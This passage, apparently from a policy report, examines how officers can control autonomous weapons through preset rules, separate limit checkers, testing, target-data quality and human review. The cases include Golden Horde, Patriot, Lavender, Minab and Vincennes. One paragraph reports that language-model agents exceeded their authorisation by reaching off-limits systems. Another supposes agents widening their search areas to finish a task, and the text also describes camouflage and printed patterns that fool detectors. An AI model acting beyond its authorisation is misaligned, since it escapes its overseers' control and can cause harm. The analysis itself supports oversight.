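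The Air Force called the flight an important step, while Scott (2021), writing for the defence publication Janes, called it a partial success. The software correctly applied the priorities set in advance, ranking the jammer below the other targets as the planner's constraints required. The fault came later, between the choice of target and the steering, so better priorities would not have prevented it.

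The fallback point limited the consequences. Somebody had decided in advance where the bombs should go if they received no updated target, and the bombs went there. Choosing a suitable place was easy on a test range, but in a war the officer would have to find one near the targets that was empty and would stay empty.

Two more flights followed in 2021. The laboratory reported that a test with four bombs in February was successful (*AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*, 2021) and that a test with six bombs in May met its three objectives (*AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations*, 2021). All three accounts come from the organisation that developed the technology. They show that preloaded rules can work on a range where the Air Force controlled the targets and the surroundings. The Air Force said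 it did not intend to put the technology into service on these bombs.

Golden Horde also restricted how the bombs could cooperate. Its software let them use only "plays" from an approved list. Each play was an established behaviour that the bombs could switch on or off under conditions fixed beforehand. This avoids much of the danger in the convoy example, where the computer could invent a plan that the officer had never seen. An officer can read through 20 plays before a mission, but the bombs cannot respond to a situation for which nobody wrote a play.

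The laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed predefined rules and approved plays. US policy uses a different standard, and almost any weapon with firm settings would meet the laboratory's.

### Limits enforced by separate software

Engineers can address much of the worry about incomplete goals by keeping the limits separate from the scoring. One program, which may be very complicated, chooses the plan, and a second, much simpler one checks each attack before the weapon can fire. It might compare the aim point with a map of the permitted area, compare the time with a deadline and count the shots already fired. If any check fails, the weapon stays locked.

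The second program can check an attack without using the first one's reasoning, so the geofence would still work even if the planner were a learned model that nobody fully understands. The checking program can also be short enough for engineers to read every line. With this arrangement, the drones in the valley couldn't fire at the bridge, however well they optimized their plan.

A checking program works best for limits on place, time and number, which are easy to measure. A rule such as "do not attack civilians" is much harder to enforce, because the program would have to recognise civilians, and for that it would need the kind of complicated model it was supposed to guard against. So the officer has to set a simpler limit, such as a boundary around a village. That boundary captures only part of what the officer means, since it doesn't protect a family driving away from the village.

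Separate software can also fail for ordinary reasons. A technician could load last month's boundary, much as somebody loaded the wrong software for Golden Horde. If both programs take the drone's position from the same receiver, one false signal gives both the wrong position, so the separation protects against bad planning but not against errors in the input data. Locking the weapon isn't always enough either, because a bomb that is already falling will land somewhere and so needs a fallback point.

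US policy favors this approach but does not require engineers to keep the limits separate from the priorities. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate safety features and protection against tampering, and requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. It also repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

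### How many tests are enough

Engineers have to show that their design works, whichever one they choose. Suppose the Air Force wants to be 95% confident that a weapon breaks its limits in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% after about 3,000 trials.

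The Air Force needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without failing. If the weapon fails once, the Air Force needs about 4,700 trials.

Golden Horde's three flights used 12 bombs. Even if all 12 had worked perfectly, the results would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, assuming the drops were independent. The first flight showed that bombs with the same faulty software do not fail independently.

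A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. If an officer launches 300 drones and each has that chance of breaking a limit, the chance that at least one will do so is about 26%.

Each additional setting multiplies the number of trials needed. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, so testing each combination 3,000 times would take about three million trials. Many real settings, such as heights and distances, have far more than two values.

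Many faults appear when two particular settings are combined, and engineers can test every such pairing with six well-chosen combinations of the ten settings, rather than all 1,024. These tests can miss a fault that needs three settings at once. Enforcing the limits in a separate checking program also reduces the testing. If only three of the ten settings affect that program, engineers have only eight combinations to test for it.

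Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but a simulated valley contains only what its designers put there. If they forget that the bridge carries a water pipe, the drones can destroy the bridge in every trial and still pass. The definition of a successful test is then incomplete, just as the goal was. The 3,000 trials support a claim only about failures that the testers can recognise, under conditions like those they tested.

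Learned models are especially sensitive to new conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes are so different. ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability, among others, before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would have to document what the training data represent and how the system is known to fail. An officer could then at least learn that the Houston model had not been trained on images of the valley.

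In October 2026, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who work on the Pentagon's new drone effort, described a different kind of proof. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, and that it would not declare systems ready "on paper."

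Combat can expose weaknesses that no test designer imagined, but much depends on what counts as performance. If units report only how many targets their drones destroyed and at what cost, the Pentagon will be choosing weapons by the same score that led to the choice of the bridge. To avoid this, it would also have to count unintended damage, which someone would have to look for.

### Weapons that change after the test

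Test results apply only to the version of the weapon that engineers tested. Most AI systems stop learning before deployment, so a tested model behaves the same way until somebody updates it. A system with continual learning keeps adjusting to new data. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej argues that certifying such a weapon means less as it learns, because a certificate describes how the weapon behaved under particular conditions at a particular time.

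An enemy could also influence what the weapon learns. Suppose a drone updates how it identifies launchers after every flight, and the enemy parks covered farm trailers next to real launchers for a month. The drone might learn to classify the trailers as launchers. "Launcher" would still be at the top of the officer's priority list, but that priority would now include trailers.

Areej acknowledges that the drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 were not learning in battle, so this concern is about future weapons. As a simple precaution, armed forces can collect data during a mission, retrain the model afterwards and test the new version before anyone uses it. The weapon then adapts more slowly, which matters in a war where both sides change their equipment every few weeks.

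Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests. Senior officials must also reapprove a weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved before. The reapproval rule works well for a new version released on a particular date, but it is harder to apply to a weapon that changes slightly every day, because each change may be too small to count as substantial. Regulators could instead measure the total change since the last approval.

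A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 raises a similar question for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk." That is sensible for a gun that another service has already examined, but with a learned model, somebody would first have to test an update to find out whether it created a new risk.

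Learning is less dangerous if a separate program that does not learn enforces the limits. A drone that has gradually learned to classify other vehicles as launchers could still attack the wrong one, but the program would keep it within the permitted area and number of shots.

### AI agents and their instructions

The Pentagon also plans to use AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster, according to NDTV. The announcement covered tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Stanley said human judgment would remain central to every targeting decision, and he did not describe agents that fire weapons.

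In 2026, leading AI companies disclosed several cases in which their language-model agents exceeded their authorisation, including by reaching external computer systems that were off limits. None of these agents controlled weapons, and some of the barriers around them had gaps. The cases show that an instruction alone can't be relied on to hold an agent back, but not how often a military agent would exceed its instructions.

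This matters for an officer's settings because people usually give such agents instructions in ordinary language. "Do not plan strikes near the bridge" is worded as a limit but works in practice like a priority of unknown weight, because the model's output also depends on the rest of its input, such as an urgent request to stop the convoy. To make the instruction a limit, engineers have to enforce it outside the model, for example with a program that rejects any target near the bridge before it reaches the officer's list.

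Agents might do harm without firing a weapon. An agent that prepares target lists could reorder the priorities or widen a search area to complete its task, and a drone that followed its settings perfectly would then carry out the agent's changes instead of what the officer intended. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. On that view, the software that supplies the drone's targets and settings would need testing as well as the drone itself.

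The simplest protection is to let the agent propose changes to the settings but allow only a person's account to make them, with a record of who approved each one. The Pentagon already applies a related rule to code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance in force since September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve changes to safety-critical functions. A similar rule for settings would stop an agent from removing the limit on the bridge without a person's approval. The officer would still have to notice any problem with a proposed change before approving it.

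## Whether the data the officer chooses are true and complete

A drone that obeys every limit will still attack a clinic if its target list describes the clinic as a barracks. Control set in advance therefore also depends on the tactical data being accurate, up to date and complete enough for the decisions the machine makes with them.

### What the officer selects

Officers usually choose among feeds, lists and thresholds that other people built, and rarely select individual facts. The captain of the destroyer can order the computer to hold fire on any contact that sends a valid reply, but technicians load the codes that determine which replies are valid, and the reply depends on a working transponder in someone else's aircraft. An officer preparing drones to hunt launchers can choose this month's library of target profiles over last month's without seeing the photographs on which either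 is based.

The American military draws the buildings on its target lists from a database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and is often updated by hand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that MARS, MIDB's more automated replacement, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, but under the targeting doctrine of April 2026 it is still the authoritative source for all target lists and no-strike lists.

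The no-strike list is one of the officer's main safeguards, but it draws on the same records as the target list, so it is not an independent check. If an analyst has recorded a school as a naval building, that one mistake can put the school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

### One record on its way to a weapon

Suppose a satellite photographs a long shed in the valley, and the shed later becomes a drone's target. The record goes through several steps in between, and each can introduce an error.

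| Step | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| A satellite photographs the shed | Cloud hides the playground beside it, or the enemy has parked a dummy launcher outside |
| An analyst identifies the shed | A barn with wide doors looks like a launcher garage |
| Somebody enters it in the database | Two swapped digits in the latitude move it 30 kilometres |
| Other analysts study the site later | They record changes in a system that does not update the database |
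| A targeting team draws up a list | The record is seven years old, and the shed is now a clinic |
| The crew loads the drone | They load last month's list |
| The drone flies to the shed | An enemy transmitter imitates satellite navigation signals and leads it off course |

Doubts about a target also tend to get lost as the data are passed on. The analyst may write "probable garage, poor image," but the database entry may have room only for "garage," and the drone receives only a pair of coordinates. An officer looking at the final list can't tell whether a target was identified from ten photographs or from one blurred picture.

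Outdated records are a problem on any long list. If 2% of buildings change use each year, about 13% will have changed after seven years, so a list of 1,000 seven-year-old records would contain about 130 wrong descriptions. The Los Angeles Times reported that some American data on Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and that when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update their data on critical targets there.

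### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq worked mostly from live radar, so their data were only seconds old. A battery's computer compared each track's speed, height and path with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery could also signal an aircraft's transponder to send a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and crews load the wrong codes.

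On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

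The crew interrogated the track and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought a crew with a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly, or at least waited. But the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and its training had focused on recognising threats in general, with little on spotting false alarms.

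The following day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but the pilot had made much the same mistake as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

On 2 April a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala. By then crews were keeping their launchers on standby to avoid another accident. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the system showed an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer at headquarters ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. The ballistic missile track was false, which Scharre attributes to interference between nearby radars.

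In the two fatal cases, the crew that fired on the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode and acted on the computer's wrong classification, while the battery that hit the Hornet fired by itself. A person can still decide to fire on a false track, but in automatic mode a second mistake, about what "ready" meant, was enough to launch the missiles.

In *Patriot System Performance*, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the main friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly and that batteries could not combine data well enough to share one picture of the sky. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended better identification, a shared picture of the sky and more operator control.

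It also pointed to the amount of friendly air traffic. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one sortie in 10,000 produced a track that looked like a missile, there would be about four false missiles and nine real ones, so almost a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. Criteria that almost never misclassify an aircraft can still be too loose if nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

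Such accidents have continued despite better equipment. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Houthi forces in Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network that shares tracks between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours the evening before. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and two jets carried the label "unknown." Navy investigators partly blamed a false belief that the network and the friend-or-foe equipment were working. The crew needed to know whether its data sources were working as well as what they showed about the aircraft.

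### Lavender's labels and thresholds

Patriot crews mostly used criteria that others had written. Israeli intelligence officers said the army adjusted its criteria during the war in Gaza in ways that exposed more civilians to attack. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six of these officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call.

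Lavender reportedly used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Engineers had trained it on examples of known members, but a source from the team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the examples. A model trained on such examples will tend to mark people who call and travel like civil defence workers. A test may not reveal this if the testers use the same loose definition.

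The army could also change the score at which Lavender marked somebody. One source said that the number of targets depended on this threshold, and that at a lower threshold the system marked police officers and civil defence staff. In an invented example that shows why, 20,000 of a million adults are fighters.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 10,000 | 16,000 |
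| Other people marked | 980 | 9,800 |
| Share of marked people who are fighters | 91% | 62% |

Lowering the threshold, without changing the model, finds 6,000 more fighters but also marks 8,820 more people who are not fighters. An officer who needs more targets by tomorrow can get them by changing this one number, and the new list will look just like the old one.

The sources said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people listed, the lists contained about 3,700 mistakes. People still had to approve each target, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. This would reveal a woman marked by mistake but not a man who had inherited a fighter's old phone. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15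 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, a limit officers also set in advance.

The Israeli army rejected this description, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. In both accounts, software brought together data about people the army might attack, but the accounts differ on what the software concluded and how carefully people checked it. Outsiders cannot settle this because the officers spoke anonymously and the army has not released the training data or records of the checks.

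Even in the officers' account, Lavender only recommended targets, and people ordered the strikes. A drone that used the same labels and threshold to attack without approval would remove even the 20 seconds of human review.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A Tomahawk of this kind flies to coordinates that people have approved, so the target data failed; the weapon did not select its own target. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

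The school building was once inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between the building and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that by 2018, images showed painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. The school also had its own website.

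The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the next few years, and nobody updated its entry. The US government therefore had the correct information for about seven years without it reaching the people who chose the targets.

The officers had a warning that the entry was old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts about records that needed checking, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which makes sense for protecting American forces but left fixed sites such as the compound until last. Central Command vetted targets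 before the campaign, but the school stayed on the list.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) confirms that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation in late November. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, though several news organisations have independently reported the outdated data. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynetnews) reports that the UN mission called the strike a war crime because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It adds that the mission believes the United States relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. If that is right, the old description of the building was not the only bad data.

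The role of AI is less clear. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons. According to Military Times, Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance. But none of the reports establishes that Maven or Claude picked out the school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials blamed people for the strike.

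Later reporting describes AI's role as indirect. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and old images. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence. Maven didn't, and there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data. These accounts are consistent with each other. Some people failed to correct the record, and others relied on software to detect the error.

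Reported death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that on 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, although the agency's own breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. The authorities then gave a total of 168, while the International Commission of Jurists (2026) gave one of at least 175. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. Someone seems to have mistaken the earlier total of 168 for the number of children and then added the teachers to it.

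In April the prosecutor in Minab published a lower count of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The UN mission used this count. It is the best available because it is later and itemised, but it comes from one side in the war, and an internet blackout made independent counting difficult. Bloomberg puts the number of children slightly higher, at 123.

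### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident during the same war involved new information that was false from the start, unlike the Minab record, which had once been true. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

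An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which recounts CNN's story. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, according to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026). Officials looked more closely at the report just before the operation and found the error.

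One source said the report "almost started a war," which is a guess about how China would have responded. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not comment. Still, the story shows how presentation can hide where a claim came from. An officer may distrust a chatbot's answer on a screen but take the same answer for the work of trained analysts when it arrives in the usual format. The officer may also think several sources support the answer, because the chatbot mixed public and secret material, when everything depends on one faulty inference.

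If an officer had put the ship on an autonomous weapon's target list, nothing would have prompted the weapon to recheck whether the ship was a valid target. Its sensors could confirm the ship's identity but not its cargo.

### Data that an enemy plants

As far as is known, nobody meant to mislead the Americans in these cases, but in war an enemy will try to. Camouflage and dummies are the oldest methods, and they also work against machines. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Camouflage makes a weapon miss a launcher, but a dummy, like the decoy beside the school, is more dangerous to bystanders because it draws fire.

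Learned models have odd weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) describes how engineers spent days training a system to detect approaching US Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, because the model had learned what people look like when they walk. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presents a printed pattern that often hid a person holding it from a widely used detection program, although any human could still see the person.

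An enemy can also attack the signals a weapon relies on. A jammer can record a radar pulse and send it back late, which makes an aircraft seem farther away or creates one that doesn't exist. Encryption makes a friend-or-foe reply hard to fake, but it gives crews more codes to distribute, and the weapon may not recognize a friendly aircraft that has yesterday's code. Requiring encrypted replies to prevent deception therefore makes accidents like the loss of the Tornado more likely.

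A chatbot that searches public sources gives an enemy another way to plant false data. Someone who wanted the US Navy to stop a particular ship could publish false shipping documents and wait for an analyst to ask the chatbot about the ship.

### Which checks would have helped

People who favour control set in advance can reply that armed forces know how to check data. Forces can compare independent sources, reject data past a certain age, and hold fire by default when data conflict or are missing. The table gives a rough judgment of what each measure would have done.

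| Case | Compare sources | Expiry date | Hold fire by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably enough | No use | Would have saved it, at a high cost |
| Hornet, 2003 | Probably enough, with aircraft positions | No use | Would have saved it, at a high cost |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Only with working links | No use | Would have saved it, at a high cost |
| Lavender, as alleged | Useful with more time per person | Some use | Useful if analysts could see conflicts |
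| Minab, 2026 | Probably enough | Enough if binding and followed by a real review | Enough if the 2019 note had been visible |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Worked | No use | Useful |

Comparing sources helps in more cases than any other check, but only if one source can be wrong without the others being wrong too. At Minab, almost any outside source would have revealed the error, including the school's website. The Los Angeles Times notes that an automatic check against Google Maps might flag such a site for a person to review. For Lavender, the data on a person's calls, contacts and movements may all come from the same phone, so if someone else now has that phone, all three will agree but describe the wrong person.

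Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could carefully check a list of 37,000 people in about a month, spending 20 minutes on each person. The army would have had to attack more slowly, but it did not have to act before an incoming missile hit.

An expiry date on records would not have helped a Patriot crew with live radar, but it fits the Minab case best. The software there already displayed warnings about old records, but commanders could dismiss them. This made a record's age a priority that speed could outweigh, when the officer's settings should have treated it as a limit. A binding rule would have kept the compound off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a recent image. But analysts had reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, so a review should renew a record only if it answers a specific question, such as whether civilians now use the site.

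Holding fire by default is much more dangerous against some targets than others. A missile never answers a friend-or-foe signal, so a battery that waits for a reply before firing will let real missiles through. In the Tornado case, tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have been a better remedy, because the battery's crew could still have fired at anything that resembled an Iraqi weapon. Delay usually does little harm when the target is a building, which will still be there next week, or a ship, which takes days to cross an ocean. An officer can account for this difference in the settings by letting a weapon fire on incomplete data only at something that is attacking.

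When software advises people, each handover gives somebody a chance to ask where a claim came from. Somebody did so with the Chinese ship, but nobody did so effectively at Minab. A weapon that fires by itself has no such handovers after launch, so its settings have to include the checks. A drone sent to a military compound could compare its camera image with the picture in its file and turn back if it detects a playground or a new wall. A drone that relies on coordinates alone would fly on to the school.

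Even if the checks are good, somebody has to find out after a strike whether they worked. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war, according to Aydogan, and later restored a few posts. If nobody visits or photographs the site after a strike, the database may wrongly record a destroyed barracks, and the next officer will use that record to plan.

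## Whether the officer can judge and intervene in time

When a strike is going wrong, someone has to stop the weapon before it hits to protect the people nearby, because checking the strike afterwards can protect only people near later targets. An officer can stop the weapon in time only if they notice that it is departing from the plan, understand what is wrong, are willing to overrule the machine, and have a working way to stop it.

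If one of these fails, the other three don't help. Suppose each holds in nine cases out of ten, independently of the rest. All four then hold in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of cases, so the officer fails to stop about one departure in three. In a real fight, the four are unlikely to be independent. Fear and a crowded screen make a problem harder both to see and to understand, so the failures would cluster when the fighting is worst.

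The officer also has to be quick. The destroyer's crew in the earlier example had about 15 seconds to stop their missile before it hit a friendly fighter with a dead transponder. If they took 5 seconds to notice the problem, 6 to check it against another source, 3 to decide and 2 to send the destruct command, they would be about a second too late, even though no step was slow. An officer who has to approve each attack doesn't have to stop a missile in flight, but still has to notice that a target is wrong and be willing to reject it.

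van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish control before a moral problem arises from control while it is happening. Deciding early leaves more time to think, while deciding late allows better information. The chapter recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance and leaving room for last-minute changes. That helps only if somebody can make the changes, and van Diggelen and colleagues count human control as meaningful only when the person has enough time and awareness to decide.

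### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 the crew of the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though the ship's data about the airliner were largely correct. US Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later found from the recorded data that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. But people in the ship's combat centre had reported that it was descending towards them, and one operator had reported a code associated with Iranian fighters.

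The captain had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch of his missiles, and his ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The equipment made this easier because the large screens in the combat centre did not display an aircraft's height. Operators had to compare successive readings on a small display to tell whether it was climbing. The Navy's review suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

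The crew saw the aircraft in good time and their missile system did what they told it, but they misunderstood what they were looking at. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its output. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. It supplied the height and the code but left people to decide what the aircraft was, so the crew's error was more that they misread measurements than that they rejected an identification.

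The case offers evidence both for and against control set in advance. A human decision at the moment of attack killed 290 people whom a good rule might have spared. But defenders of such rules also rely on a crew to catch the system's mistakes, and this crew could not recognise an airliner that was behaving normally.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Researchers have worried more about crews believing a machine than about crews misreading it. Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, leads people to reject a machine's advice when accepting it would be wiser. An officer prone to either will misjudge when to overrule the machine.

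Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, had written about automation bias in time-critical military systems by 2004, and her research included the retargeting of missiles in flight. Later experiments were mostly small and American, and few dealt with military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn therefore surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

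Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, received advice, and could then change their answers. Those with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The results are consistent with this, but changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and in this survey it was often right.

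Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of their wings and the shape of their wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more, with some features hidden.

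In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was correct.

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
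| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Wrong AI advice followed (adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |

The figures in the last row cover only the easier rounds, in which people could check the picture for themselves, and are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The ranges of uncertainty, 4 to 12% for the cadets and 15 to 21% for the public, don't overlap. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, as officers should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

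The reason the groups differed is less clear. The public scored 52% in practice, about what people would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit, came from one country and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the result, but they don't claim to have proved it. Knowledge of AI did not predict whether someone would follow wrong advice.

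The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias, but that figure is doubtful. The paper says it analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, about half of the rounds with advice should qualify. The public had roughly 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, so about 780 should have been included, but the paper counts 1,592. The total therefore seems to include people who answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer because the AI agreed with it. If so, 45% is much too high, and the figures for following wrong advice are probably too low.

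The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when no warning comes, which is the main risk for an officer watching an autonomous weapon that seems to be working. Its advice was wrong about half the time, and people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. An officer who has watched a system correctly identify 200 launchers may be much less ready to doubt its next identification than a cadet is to doubt the advice in a ten-round test.

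### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and an officer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and approves everything else. The force then attacks 970 targets, 70 of them wrong, so the officer's review has reduced the share of mistaken attacks from 10% to about 7%.

That benefits the people at those 30 places, but a cautious officer will also reject some correct targets. If the officer rejects 90 of the 900 correct targets, the force attacks 880 targets, and 8% of the attacks are mistakes. A commander who counts only destroyed targets might conclude that the officer does more harm than good.

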